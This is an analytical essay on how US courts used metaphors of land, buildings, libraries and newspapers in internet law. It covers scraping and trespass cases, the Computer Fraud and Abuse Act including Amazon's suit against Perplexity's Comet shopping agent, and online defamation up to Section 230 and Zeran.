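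Werdegar replied in a footnote that Brown had compared the email system to a car, a plot of land, a toothbrush, a head of livestock and a mooring buoy, and that these "colorful analogies" obscured the fact that Hamidi had used communications equipment to communicate. This criticism is a little unfair, since Werdegar used comparisons too, including the mailbox and a protester with a bullhorn outside the headquarters. But she compared Intel's computers to telephones and fax machines, which the law already treated as chattels, so she could reach her result without moving the server into another category.

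### Whether owners should have the right anyway

Whether a right to exclude would be good policy is a separate question. Under a property rule, an outsider needs the owner's consent and a court will enforce a refusal, whereas under a liability rule the outsider may go ahead but must pay for any harm. Epstein wanted a property rule for servers. He expected owners to leave access open in most cases, because they gain from visitors, and to negotiate individually with the few they refused.

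Lemley, who filed a brief in *Hamidi* for a group of professors, replied that email users would need advance permission from everyone they wrote to and from the owner of every server along the way. He said that following a link to a site would be a trespass if the site's owner objected. Lessig added that each refusal harms people outside the negotiation, since the network is valuable to everyone largely because machines can reach one another without permission.

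Patricia Bellia, a law professor at Notre Dame, defended a property rule in *Defending Cyberproperty* (2004). She argued that owners who cannot get help from a court may put up technical barriers instead of staying open. A fair comparison is therefore between a legal right to exclude and a network with more technical barriers. The eBay record lends her some support, because eBay had blocked 169 IP addresses without keeping Bidder's Edge out. The Restatement's drafters assumed that an owner could deal with harmless meddling himself, which is less true of a website than of a horse.

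The evidence on the negotiations Epstein expected is mixed. eBay and Bidder's Edge were identifiable companies with good reason to make a deal, yet they twice failed to reach one. Whyte suspected that eBay's motion was partly a tactic to improve its bargaining position. But a market in access did eventually develop. According to Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic, both Google and OpenAI have signed licences for the forum's data. The companies reached those deals without any general rule that a server is inviolable.

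In *Hamidi*, Werdegar wrote for the majority that the judges would be "acting rashly" to treat servers as land while scholars still disagreed about it, and left any new rule to the state legislature. The holding ended the argument in California law that unwanted contact with a server is enough on its own to be a trespass.

### Terms of service

Register.com sold domain names and had to publish its customers' contact details in a public database. Verio, which sold web hosting, sent a robot through the database every day to find sales leads. Register.com sued for trespass and breach of contract, among other things, and won a court order against Verio in December 2000. The trial judge found trespass although Register.com could not measure the burden on its system. She relied on a Register.com executive's belief that every internet business would do the same if Verio won.

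Verio disputed the contract claim by arguing that it had never agreed to Register.com's terms, because Register.com displayed them only after answering each query. The federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in 2004 with a comparison to a roadside fruit stand. A visitor takes an apple, bites into it and only then sees a sign giving the price. He may have an excuse for not paying that day, but not if he returns several times a day for more. Here the comparison mostly illustrated existing contract law, under which someone who keeps taking a benefit, knowing the terms attached to it, accepts those terms.

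After *Hamidi*, contract suited website owners better than trespass because a breach need not strain a server and the owner writes the rules. A notice that forbids robots can give an owner much of what Epstein wanted from the land rule. (Owners also turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal computer crime statute.) But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reports that Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta in its suit over the scraping company Bright Data in January 2024 because Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged off.

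The other limit is that the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims equivalent to copyright. A claim survives only if it has an extra element that changes its nature. Judge Whyte held in 2000 that a right to keep others off one's physical equipment is such an element, but the judge in *Ticketmaster* had ruled the other way two months earlier.

X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping posts and selling them, and in May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed all of X's claims. The claims about access to X's servers failed partly because trespass to chattels requires an injury and X had not alleged one. The claims about copying and selling the posts failed because they conflicted with federal copyright law. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), Alsup reasoned that X's terms would give it something close to ownership of posts that belong to its users or to nobody, and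 would stop other people from making fair use of them.

X then rewrote its complaint to allege that scrapers' unusual traffic caused isolated server failures and a "glitchy, lagged user experience", and that it had avoided worse problems only by spending millions of dollars on extra capacity. In November 2024 Alsup held that this was enough to allege server impairment. According to internetcases, a blog on internet law, he let the claims for trespass and breach of contract proceed to the extent that they rested on that impairment. MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules* reports that he again refused the claims over the posts themselves. X still had to prove the strain it described. Under this approach, which is close to the traditional chattel rule, an owner can use state law to protect the machine but not to control what other people copy from it.

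### Reddit and Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on June 4, 2025, for copying posts to train its AI model, Claude. It pleaded trespass to chattels, breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. Masnick and Cushing of the blog Techdirt point out that Reddit's users, not the company, hold the copyright in their posts. According to Claims Journal's *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data* (2025), Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself.

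The trespass claim follows *eBay* closely. Reddit says that Anthropic's bots used up server capacity and that the conduct will do more damage "if continued or replicated unchecked". Whyte had written of crawling "allowed to continue unchecked" and of the imitators it would encourage. Unlike eBay, Reddit pays outside companies by volume to deliver its pages, so every request adds to its bill.

Reddit's numbers look much weaker than eBay's. Reddit counts more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the months after July 2024, when Anthropic said it had already stopped. If those visits were spread evenly up to the lawsuit, that is a few hundred a day on a site with over 100 million daily users, while Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day. Reddit's count leaves out whatever Anthropic copied earlier, and bots may request far more in one visit than a person does, but a court that applies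 *Hamidi* strictly will want evidence of measurable harm. By its own account, Reddit's real losses are the licence fee Anthropic never paid and the weakening of its privacy promises to users, neither of which is damage to a server.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that four of the five claims, all but trespass, were in substance copyright claims. Reddit replied by analogy that whether a company may steal books from a bookshop is a separate question from whether it may train AI on books it acquired lawfully. On March 30, 2026, after mediation had failed, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court. According to *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, she found that each claim had an extra element beyond those of a copyright claim, such as the user agreement's limits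 on scraping or the bypassing of technical safeguards.

Thompson's order decides only where the case will be heard, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Thompson wrote as though Reddit had already proved much of its case, and found the two companies "contractually bound" by the user agreement. But the order rested on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had still not had to answer on the merits in September 2026. Anthropic's lawyer had called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". Anthropic can raise copyright again as a defence in the state court, where the judge is free to follow Alsup's reasoning. The judge's choice matters a great deal because fair use, which has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence to copyright infringement and not to breach of contract.

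Some owners have turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which requires neither a contract nor strain on a server. This federal statute forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Reddit used it against SerpApi, a company that had scraped Reddit posts from Google's search results, and against the AI search engine Perplexity. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a federal judge largely let the case proceed and held that CAPTCHA puzzles and bot detection can count as access controls even when any human visitor can read the same posts. But in July 2026 another judge dismissed Google's similar suit over its search results, leaving Google free to refile.

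## Using a computer as entering a building

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not require a website owner to prove harm to a machine, as trespass to chattels does, or an agreement, as breach of contract does. It is also a criminal statute, so a defendant may face prison as well as damages. Congress passed the first version in 1984, the year after the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A House committee cited the film as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do over a telephone line.

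The 1984 statute covered little more than classified information, financial records and government machines. Congress rewrote it in 1986, gave victims the right to sue in 1994, and later extended the main offence to practically any computer connected to the internet.

A person commits that offence by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding the authorization he has, and thereby obtaining information. Congress never defined "access" or "authorization". In 1986 it defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get information one is "not entitled so to obtain", which leaves judges to decide what makes someone entitled. The comparison with a building came from Congress, and judges had to work out what it meant. In its 1984 report, the House committee compared the crime to breaking and entering, and contrasted it with using a computer to commit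 some other crime, as a robber uses a gun.

An owner who sues must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The loss can include the cost of investigating and responding to the intrusion, which is similar to the cost that California's highest court refused to count as harm in *Hamidi*.

### Keys, rules and disloyal employees

The early cases resembled burglary. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the internet. He argued that he had permission to use some of the connected machines and had at most exceeded that permission. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, because his program guessed passwords and exploited flaws in mail and directory software, using that software in ways unrelated to its intended function.

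The building metaphor was harder to apply to employees, because their employers had already let them in. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who planned to leave and compete with his employer wiped the files from his work laptop. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that his disloyalty had ended his authority to use the machine. Under that reading, an employee becomes an intruder when his intentions change, even though nothing about the computer has changed.

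Prosecutors then applied the same reasoning to a website's terms of service. Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, had helped deceive a 13-year-old neighbour with a MySpace profile of an invented boy, and the girl later killed herself. MySpace's terms required truthful information, so prosecutors charged Drew with unauthorized access to MySpace's servers. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but in 2009 the trial judge threw out the verdict. He reasoned that if breaking a website's terms were enough for a conviction, website owners would decide what counted as a crime, and ordinary users would have no fair warning.

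In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), employees of a recruitment firm had broken its rules by taking names from a database they had permission to use and passing them to a former colleague. The Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA restricts access to information, not what people do with it afterwards. The judges noted that if breaking rules on use violated the Act, someone who lied about his height on a dating site might be a federal criminal.

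The analogy to physical trespass could have supported either result. Land law recognizes consent limited to a purpose, so a plumber who comes to fix the sink and reads the family's letters may well be a trespasser, though few people would call him a burglar.

### Permission from the friend and from the bank

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned access to a computer after its owner had withdrawn permission. Power Ventures ran a site where people could manage several social media accounts at once. In December 2008 it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to send promotional invitations to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

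The Ninth Circuit held that breaching Facebook's terms was not, by itself, a violation of the CFAA. Until the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought its members' consent was enough. After that, Power was accessing Facebook's computers without authorization. Facebook could sue because its staff had spent more than $5,000 worth of time dealing with Power.

The judges explained this by analogy to a bank. A man lends a friend the key to his safe deposit box, and the friend arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank throws the friend out and bans him. Having the key does not entitle him to come back, because he needs the bank's permission to enter the building as well as the box owner's permission to open the box.

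This comparison made it seem natural that a member's consent counted for so little. If the judges had compared a Facebook account to a rented flat, they might have decided the other way, since a landlord normally cannot turn away a tenant's guests merely because he dislikes them. A bank has strong reasons to control who comes in, and the shotgun makes refusing entry look obviously right, whereas Power had brought nothing worse than unwanted invitations. The rule can still be defended without the bank comparison, because the servers belonged to Facebook.

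### Gates up or down

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* tested whether an owner could use the same kind of letter to keep someone out of pages that anyone can read. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ won a preliminary order barring LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had put its members' data behind a login. It also relied on the 1984 report's comparison with breaking and entering, reasoning that the comparison did not fit pages open to the public.

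The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA's authorization language in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had permission to search a database of licence plates for police work. He ran a search for an acquaintance who had promised him about $5,000 and was cooperating with the FBI. The Court voted six to three to reverse his conviction under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of the computer that is closed to him, such as a file, folder or database. Someone who misuses information from a part that is open to him does not commit this crime, whatever his motive. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry.

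Barrett based her decision mainly on the wording of the statute, but she also worried about the consequences, as IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recalls. The government's reading would have attached criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", including, she thought, reading the news on a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on the law of trespass to land. A person with permission to enter for one purpose trespasses if he enters for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently.

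Writing for the majority, Barrett left open in a footnote whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a limit in a contract or policy, such as a rule in a staff handbook.

After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court sent *hiQ* back to the Ninth Circuit, which reached the same result in 2022. The judges used the gate metaphor from *Van Buren* and reasoned that a public website has no gate to raise or lower. Later that year, however, the trial judge held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

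### Kerr on choosing the norms

Lemley's objection that nobody travels to a website applies to the CFAA as well. But Orin Kerr, a law professor who once prosecuted computer crimes, argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that the law cannot drop the comparison to buildings and ask a purely technical question instead. He starts with trespass to buildings, which also depends on unwritten social norms. Strangers may walk through a shop's open front door during business hours, for example, but they may not enter a house just because it is unlocked. Whether an entry is trespass depends on the kind of place, how the person got in and the circumstances.

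Code cannot replace these norms. A server sends a page to anyone who enters the correct password, including someone who guessed another person's. To call the guesser unauthorized, a judge has to understand what a password is for. Judges also have to understand the purpose of an IP address block, a cookie or a CAPTCHA to decide whether it bars entry, like a locked door, or only slows visitors down.

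People settled most of the norms for entering buildings long ago, but they have not done so for computers, and Kerr worries that judges will treat their own guesses about proper behaviour as established facts. He therefore wants courts to choose the norms deliberately, by asking which rule would work best for the network. He favours a rule based on authentication, under which the web is open by default and a person trespasses by getting past a requirement to prove who he is, such as a password. Under this rule, terms of use and IP address blocks do not close a site to the public. Someone who uses an account with its holder's permission, and on the holder's behalf, shares the holder's authorization.

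The last of these rules conflicts with *Power Ventures*, where the members' consent stopped mattering once Facebook objected. Under Kerr's scheme, an owner who has published a page also cannot use the CFAA against a visitor he has expressly told to stay away. This is a real drawback, but it would be larger if the CFAA were the owner's only protection. In *hiQ*, LinkedIn won under its contract what it had failed to win under the CFAA.

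### How Comet shops

The conflict between the user's permission and the owner's returned with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks at a user's request. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent, the Assistant. The browser runs on the user's own computer. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the two work together when someone asks the Assistant to find, say, a kettle on Amazon:

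1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send it back to the Assistant.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

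Perplexity's servers thus choose the steps, but every request reaches Amazon from the shopper's machine.

Amazon wanted AI agents to identify themselves and did not want Perplexity's agent, Comet, in its store at all. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

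Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and California's computer crime statute. In its complaint, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder like any other, whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, though she thought the question close. She reasoned that the shoppers' permission did not matter because Amazon had withdrawn its own. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes her ruling as an extension of *Power Ventures* to AI agents, and the facts of the two cases are closely similar. In both, a company objected by letter and blocked a service that customers had authorized, and the service got around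 the block. In terms of the bank comparison, the shoppers had lent Perplexity a key, but Amazon had told it to keep out of the building. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it took effect, while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

### The two sides on appeal

Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's computers, because none of its own computers had contacted them. It said that any intention to reach a password-protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the shopper who instructed the Assistant. It compared the Assistant to the feature in Apple's Safari browser that fills in a customer's address and card details. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of an "alarming expansion" of the CFAA, far beyond the "breaking and entering" that Congress had in mind.

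Amazon replied that a browser that fills in an address does not decide where to go next, whereas Perplexity's servers did. Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Amazon also argued that courts had forbidden similar intrusions for as long as trespass laws had existed, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026).

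Each comparison leaves out an important difference. Autofill does not browse, compare products or click through the store. A human shopper hired by Perplexity would use their own computer, whereas Comet's requests come from the customer's. The judges did not choose between the two comparisons, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

### "A tool, not a person"

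On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three-judge panel, first found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. He accepted the account of Comet's design in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others had joined.

He then asked whether Perplexity gained access through the Assistant. Following *Van Buren*, he took access to mean entering a system or part of one. He concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

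*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) shows that the support for that sentence is thin. Smith cited a dictionary and a definition of "whoever" that Congress wrote for its firearms laws. That definition also includes corporations, so Perplexity is a "person" too. Calling the Assistant a tool therefore rules out only the Assistant as the "person." It leaves open who is using the tool, and the shopper and Perplexity both have some claim to be the user.

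The answer depended on the route the requests took. If a woman walks round a department store while a friend on the phone tells her which shelf to try, only the woman is in the store. The comparison becomes less convincing as the friend makes more of the decisions, and Amazon argued that Perplexity was making most of them. But if access means entry, somebody has to go in, and none of Perplexity's computers had. Website owners had used the building comparison for two decades to broaden the CFAA, but here it narrowed the statute because the judges took it fairly literally.

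The judges also avoided the harder question in *Power Ventures*, where Power had connected to Facebook from its own addresses. Since Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all, they did not need to decide whether its access was authorized, and the letter and the evaded block no longer mattered. They did not adopt Kerr's view that an account holder can share her authorization. An AI company that runs the browser in its own data centre would still have to deal with the rule about the bank. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' sites. It is a little odd that liability under a hacking statute depends on where the browser runs, when the shopper's request and the resulting order could be identical.

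Smith had two further reasons that did not depend on the word "tool". Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity had hacked Amazon, its customers might be criminally liable for helping it to do so from their own accounts. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that a judge at the June hearing had already worried about "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old statute to AI. These reasons probably mattered at least as much as the definition.

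Amazon's claim under the Californian statute failed too. That statute also covers a person who causes unauthorized access, which could include a company whose servers choose each click, but Smith again identified the user as that person. This is the least developed part of the ruling, since two parties can cause the same event.

### What the ruling left open

Smith limited the holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the existing record, and he disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. Because the panel was reviewing a preliminary injunction, it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, which went back to Chesney's court. It did not rule on tort claims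 against the makers of agents or on whether an AI company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people.

Shoppers may be worse off. In a footnote, the panel noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A shopper who sends an agent against those terms may be in breach of contract. The breach alone would not be a federal crime, at least under *Power Ventures*, but the same precedent could apply to her if Amazon banned her personally and she came back. Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's post, places the case among the internet's "whodunit" disputes. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that customers of the cable company Cablevision, not the company, made the copies when they pressed the record button on a remote video recorder. But in 2007, Ticketmaster had won against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy up seats. Goldman expects courts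 to look more closely at how much a software company does for its users, and to reach inconsistent results.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes its warning about "potentially destructive AI agents" that may "enter" website owners' "secure systems". The worry is reasonable, because an agent that makes a mistake inside someone's account can do damage that neither the shopper nor Amazon intended. But it supports a rule about dangerous agents, and the CFAA's test of authorization has little to do with how dangerous a visitor is. The court refused the request on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

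According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon then turned to contract law, as LinkedIn had done, in an amended complaint filed on September 21. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers worked. If Amazon can show that those servers communicate with its store more directly than the judges believed, their August 4 reasoning would lose its factual basis.

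That weekend Amazon had also blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". An Amazon spokesperson no longer spoke of intruders but compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and to an online travel agency that sells an airline's tickets. Neither comparison shows that a duty to respect such a decision exists without legislation or a contract. California had to pass a statute in 2020 to make delivery apps get a restaurant's agreement first. Ryanair sued Booking.com under the CFAA over the sale of its tickets, and a jury found for the airline in 2024. The judge set the verdict aside the next year because Ryanair had not proved a loss of $5,000.

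## The online service as publisher or bookshop, 1991 to 1997

eBay and Amazon sued outsiders they wanted to keep away from their computers. Defamation cases put online services on the other side of the courtroom, because the service had let the writer in and someone else suffered for what he wrote. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation, and libel is its written form. Long before the internet, judges had worked out who besides the author must pay for a libel, and the answer varied with the business that had helped to spread it. In the 1990s they had to decide which of those businesses an online service resembled.

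### One false post under three rules

At common law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is as responsible for it as the person who first made it (Internet Law Treatise, *Defamation in Cyberspace*). Over time, judges softened this rule for some businesses.

Suppose someone using a false name writes on an online forum that a local bakery puts sawdust in its bread, which is untrue. The baker telephones the company that runs the forum and asks it to delete the post. A week later, the post is still up. The writer is liable, but the baker would have to find him. Whether the company is also liable depends on what a judge compares it to.

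An online service that resembles a newspaper is a publisher, and it can be liable for a defamatory statement from the day the statement appears, even if nobody has complained. Newspaper editors choose what to print and read it first, so they have a duty to check it. Since 1974, the Supreme Court has required a private person who sues to prove that the publisher was at least careless about the truth.

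A company that resembles a bookshop, a library or a newsstand is a distributor. It owes the baker nothing for Monday and Tuesday, unless it had reason to suspect the post, because booksellers are not expected to have read everything they stock. Once it knows about the post on Wednesday, it becomes liable if it leaves the post up. This rule has constitutional support from *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who had stocked an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for books they had not read, they would stock only the few they had.

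A company that resembles a telephone company is a carrier, and it may not be liable for a defamatory message even after the person defamed has complained. In 1974 New York's highest court decided a bishop's suit against a telephone company whose customer played recorded attacks on him to anyone who called a certain number. The bishop had told the company about the recordings, but the court held that it had not published them and was not liable. Telegraph companies, whose clerks handled the words, had less legal protection.

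### CompuServe as a library

*Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991) came before Judge Peter Leisure of the federal trial court in Manhattan. CompuServe sold access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. Its Journalism Forum carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about the broadcasting business. In 1990 Robert Blanchard and his company, Cubby, developed a rival called *Skuttlebut*. According to their complaint, *Rumorville* then called *Skuttlebut* a "new start-up scam" and reported that a previous employer had "bounced" Blanchard.

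CompuServe had very little to do with what *Rumorville* published. An independent firm ran the forum under contract, and the newsletter's publisher had a contract with that firm, not with CompuServe. The publisher loaded each issue directly onto CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it immediately. CompuServe took no share of the newsletter's fees, and it said that nobody had complained about *Rumorville* before the lawsuit.

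Judge Leisure called the service "in essence an electronic, for-profit library", in a passage reprinted in EFF's *The CompuServe Case* (1992). He reasoned that CompuServe could refuse to carry a publication, but once it carried one it had little or no control over the contents. It could no more examine every publication for libel than a bookshop could. He therefore asked whether CompuServe "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. Blanchard had no evidence that it did, so he lost without a trial.

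Leisure's argument mostly did not need the library comparison. He could have gone straight from the impossibility of reading everything to the rule in *Smith*. The comparison also fitted unusually well, because *Rumorville* was a publication with its own publisher, unlike a message that a subscriber types into a forum. But it obscured the fact that CompuServe had something like an editor. It had hired an outside firm to run the forum, and that firm could edit and delete the contents under standards CompuServe had set.

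Mike Godwin, a lawyer at EFF, thought the ruling might become a model for other courts, though it did not bind them. EFF also noticed that the bookshop comparison might not apply to Prodigy. It wrote that nobody would expect a service to read messages before they appeared, but added in brackets that "this excludes Prodigy".

### Prodigy as a newspaper

Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and advertised itself as a family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that a share offering by Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, was a "major criminal fraud", and that the firm was a "cult of brokers" who lied for a living. Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, sued Prodigy for $200 million, or about $100 for each of its subscribers. (Truth is a defence to libel, and the user was not far wrong. Regulators expelled the firm from the industry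 in 1996, Porush later pleaded guilty to fraud, and Martin Scorsese made a film about the firm, *The Wolf of Wall Street*.)

Justice Stuart Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. Ain sat in New York's trial court, which the state confusingly calls its Supreme Court. He relied on several facts:

- Prodigy's own director of communications had written newspaper articles saying that the company controlled what appeared on its boards, and likening it to a newspaper.
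- It published guidelines on what users could post.
- Its software automatically scanned every message for offensive language.
- It appointed "Board Leaders" to enforce the guidelines, and they could delete a message and send the writer a ready-made explanation.

Prodigy answered that it had stopped reading messages by hand before the disputed ones appeared, and that nobody could read 60,000 a day. At one minute each, that would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Ain was not persuaded, partly because Prodigy had produced no documents showing when its policy changed. He said he fully agreed with *Cubby* and thought that bulletin boards should generally count as bookshops or libraries, but he found that Prodigy's own choices had made it an exception.

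The newspaper comparison fitted worse than the library comparison had in *Cubby*, and Ain relied on it much more. A newspaper's editor reads a story before printing it and could notice a libel. Prodigy's software looked for rude words, and an accusation of fraud need not contain any. By controlling manners on its boards, Prodigy had become responsible for the accuracy of everything its users wrote. Prodigy also had less editorial staff than the comparison implied, because its Board Leaders were contractors under an agreement that they were not its agents. Ain looked at how much Prodigy directed them and held that the leader of "Money Talk" was its agent anyway. Similar scrutiny of CompuServe's contractor might have made the two companies harder to tell apart.

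Together the two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate. A company that deleted nothing was treated as a bookshop, liable only for libels it knew about, while one that deleted obscenities might be treated as a newspaper, liable for every libel it missed. Ain saw this objection and replied that the market would "compensate a network for its increased control", since some families would pay more for a cleaner service. That is possible, but the higher price would have to cover lawsuits on the scale of Stratton Oakmont's, and a cheaper service could avoid that cost by not moderating.

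The ruling left open whether Prodigy had to pay anything. MediaLawLetter (1995), a newsletter for media lawyers, reported that it opened the way to a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had been careful enough. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in October, before any trial, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), a notice by a press-freedom group. Prodigy said it was sorry if the messages had caused injury, and Stratton Oakmont agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling. Ain refused that request in December, according to *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. et al. v. Prodigy Services Company, et al*, an entry in Martin Samson's online library of internet cases.

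### What Cox and Wyden wrote

Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, thought the law was rewarding the wrong company. On August 4, 1995, Cox told the House that a court had cleared CompuServe, which "just let everything come onto your computer" without trying to screen it. The House passed their amendment to a telecommunications bill that day, 420 to 4.

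The Senate had chosen criminal penalties for putting indecent material where children could see it, which provoked Barlow's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Congress enacted both the Senate's measure and Cox and Wyden's in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down most of the indecency provisions the next year, but nobody had challenged Cox and Wyden's part, which became Section 230. Its title in the US Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2017), reflects its origin as an answer to *Stratton Oakmont*.

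The statute's main protections are in two subsections. Under subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", the statute's term for an online service, "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. Under (c)(2), no provider or user "shall be held liable on account of" restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material. Neither subsection changes federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

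Under Section 230(c)(1), the company that hosts the post about the bakery is not liable for it as a newspaper would be, however many other posts it has deleted. If the company deletes this one, (c)(2) protects it from a suit by the writer. But neither subsection specifies whether the company is liable if the baker calls on Wednesday to complain and it leaves the post up.

Cox and Wyden wanted online services to be able to moderate without being classed as newspapers, yet they wrote Section 230(c)(1) in the language of that classification. The subsection forbids treating a service as the publisher or speaker of other people's content. Congress defined "interactive computer service" but not "publisher" or "speaker", so judges must look to libel law to decide what those words cover. In (c)(2), Congress used the phrase "held liable", which judges can apply without knowing libel law.

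The courts might have dealt with *Stratton Oakmont* without Congress. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), someone had used a teenage boy's name to send threats and post vulgar messages. New York's highest court applied the common law, compared Prodigy's email service to a telephone company, and held that removing some vulgar messages from its bulletin boards did not make Prodigy the publisher of millions of others. *Stratton Oakmont*, a trial court ruling, thus lost its force in New York, but Congress had already written Section 230 in response to it three years earlier.

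### *Zeran v. America Online*

On April 25, 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone advertised "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with jokes about the bombing on a bulletin board run by America Online (AOL). The advertisement told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received many abusive calls and some death threats, but he could not change his number because he ran his business from home.

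Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, recounts what followed, taking Zeran's allegations as true because the case never reached trial. Zeran called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the advertisement but said that AOL did not post retractions. New advertisements appeared over the next several days, while Zeran kept calling AOL. By April 30 his phone was ringing about every two minutes. On May 1 an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first advertisement on air and urged listeners to call. The police watched Zeran's house to protect him. The calls to Zeran fell to 15 a day only in mid-May, after a newspaper exposed the hoax.

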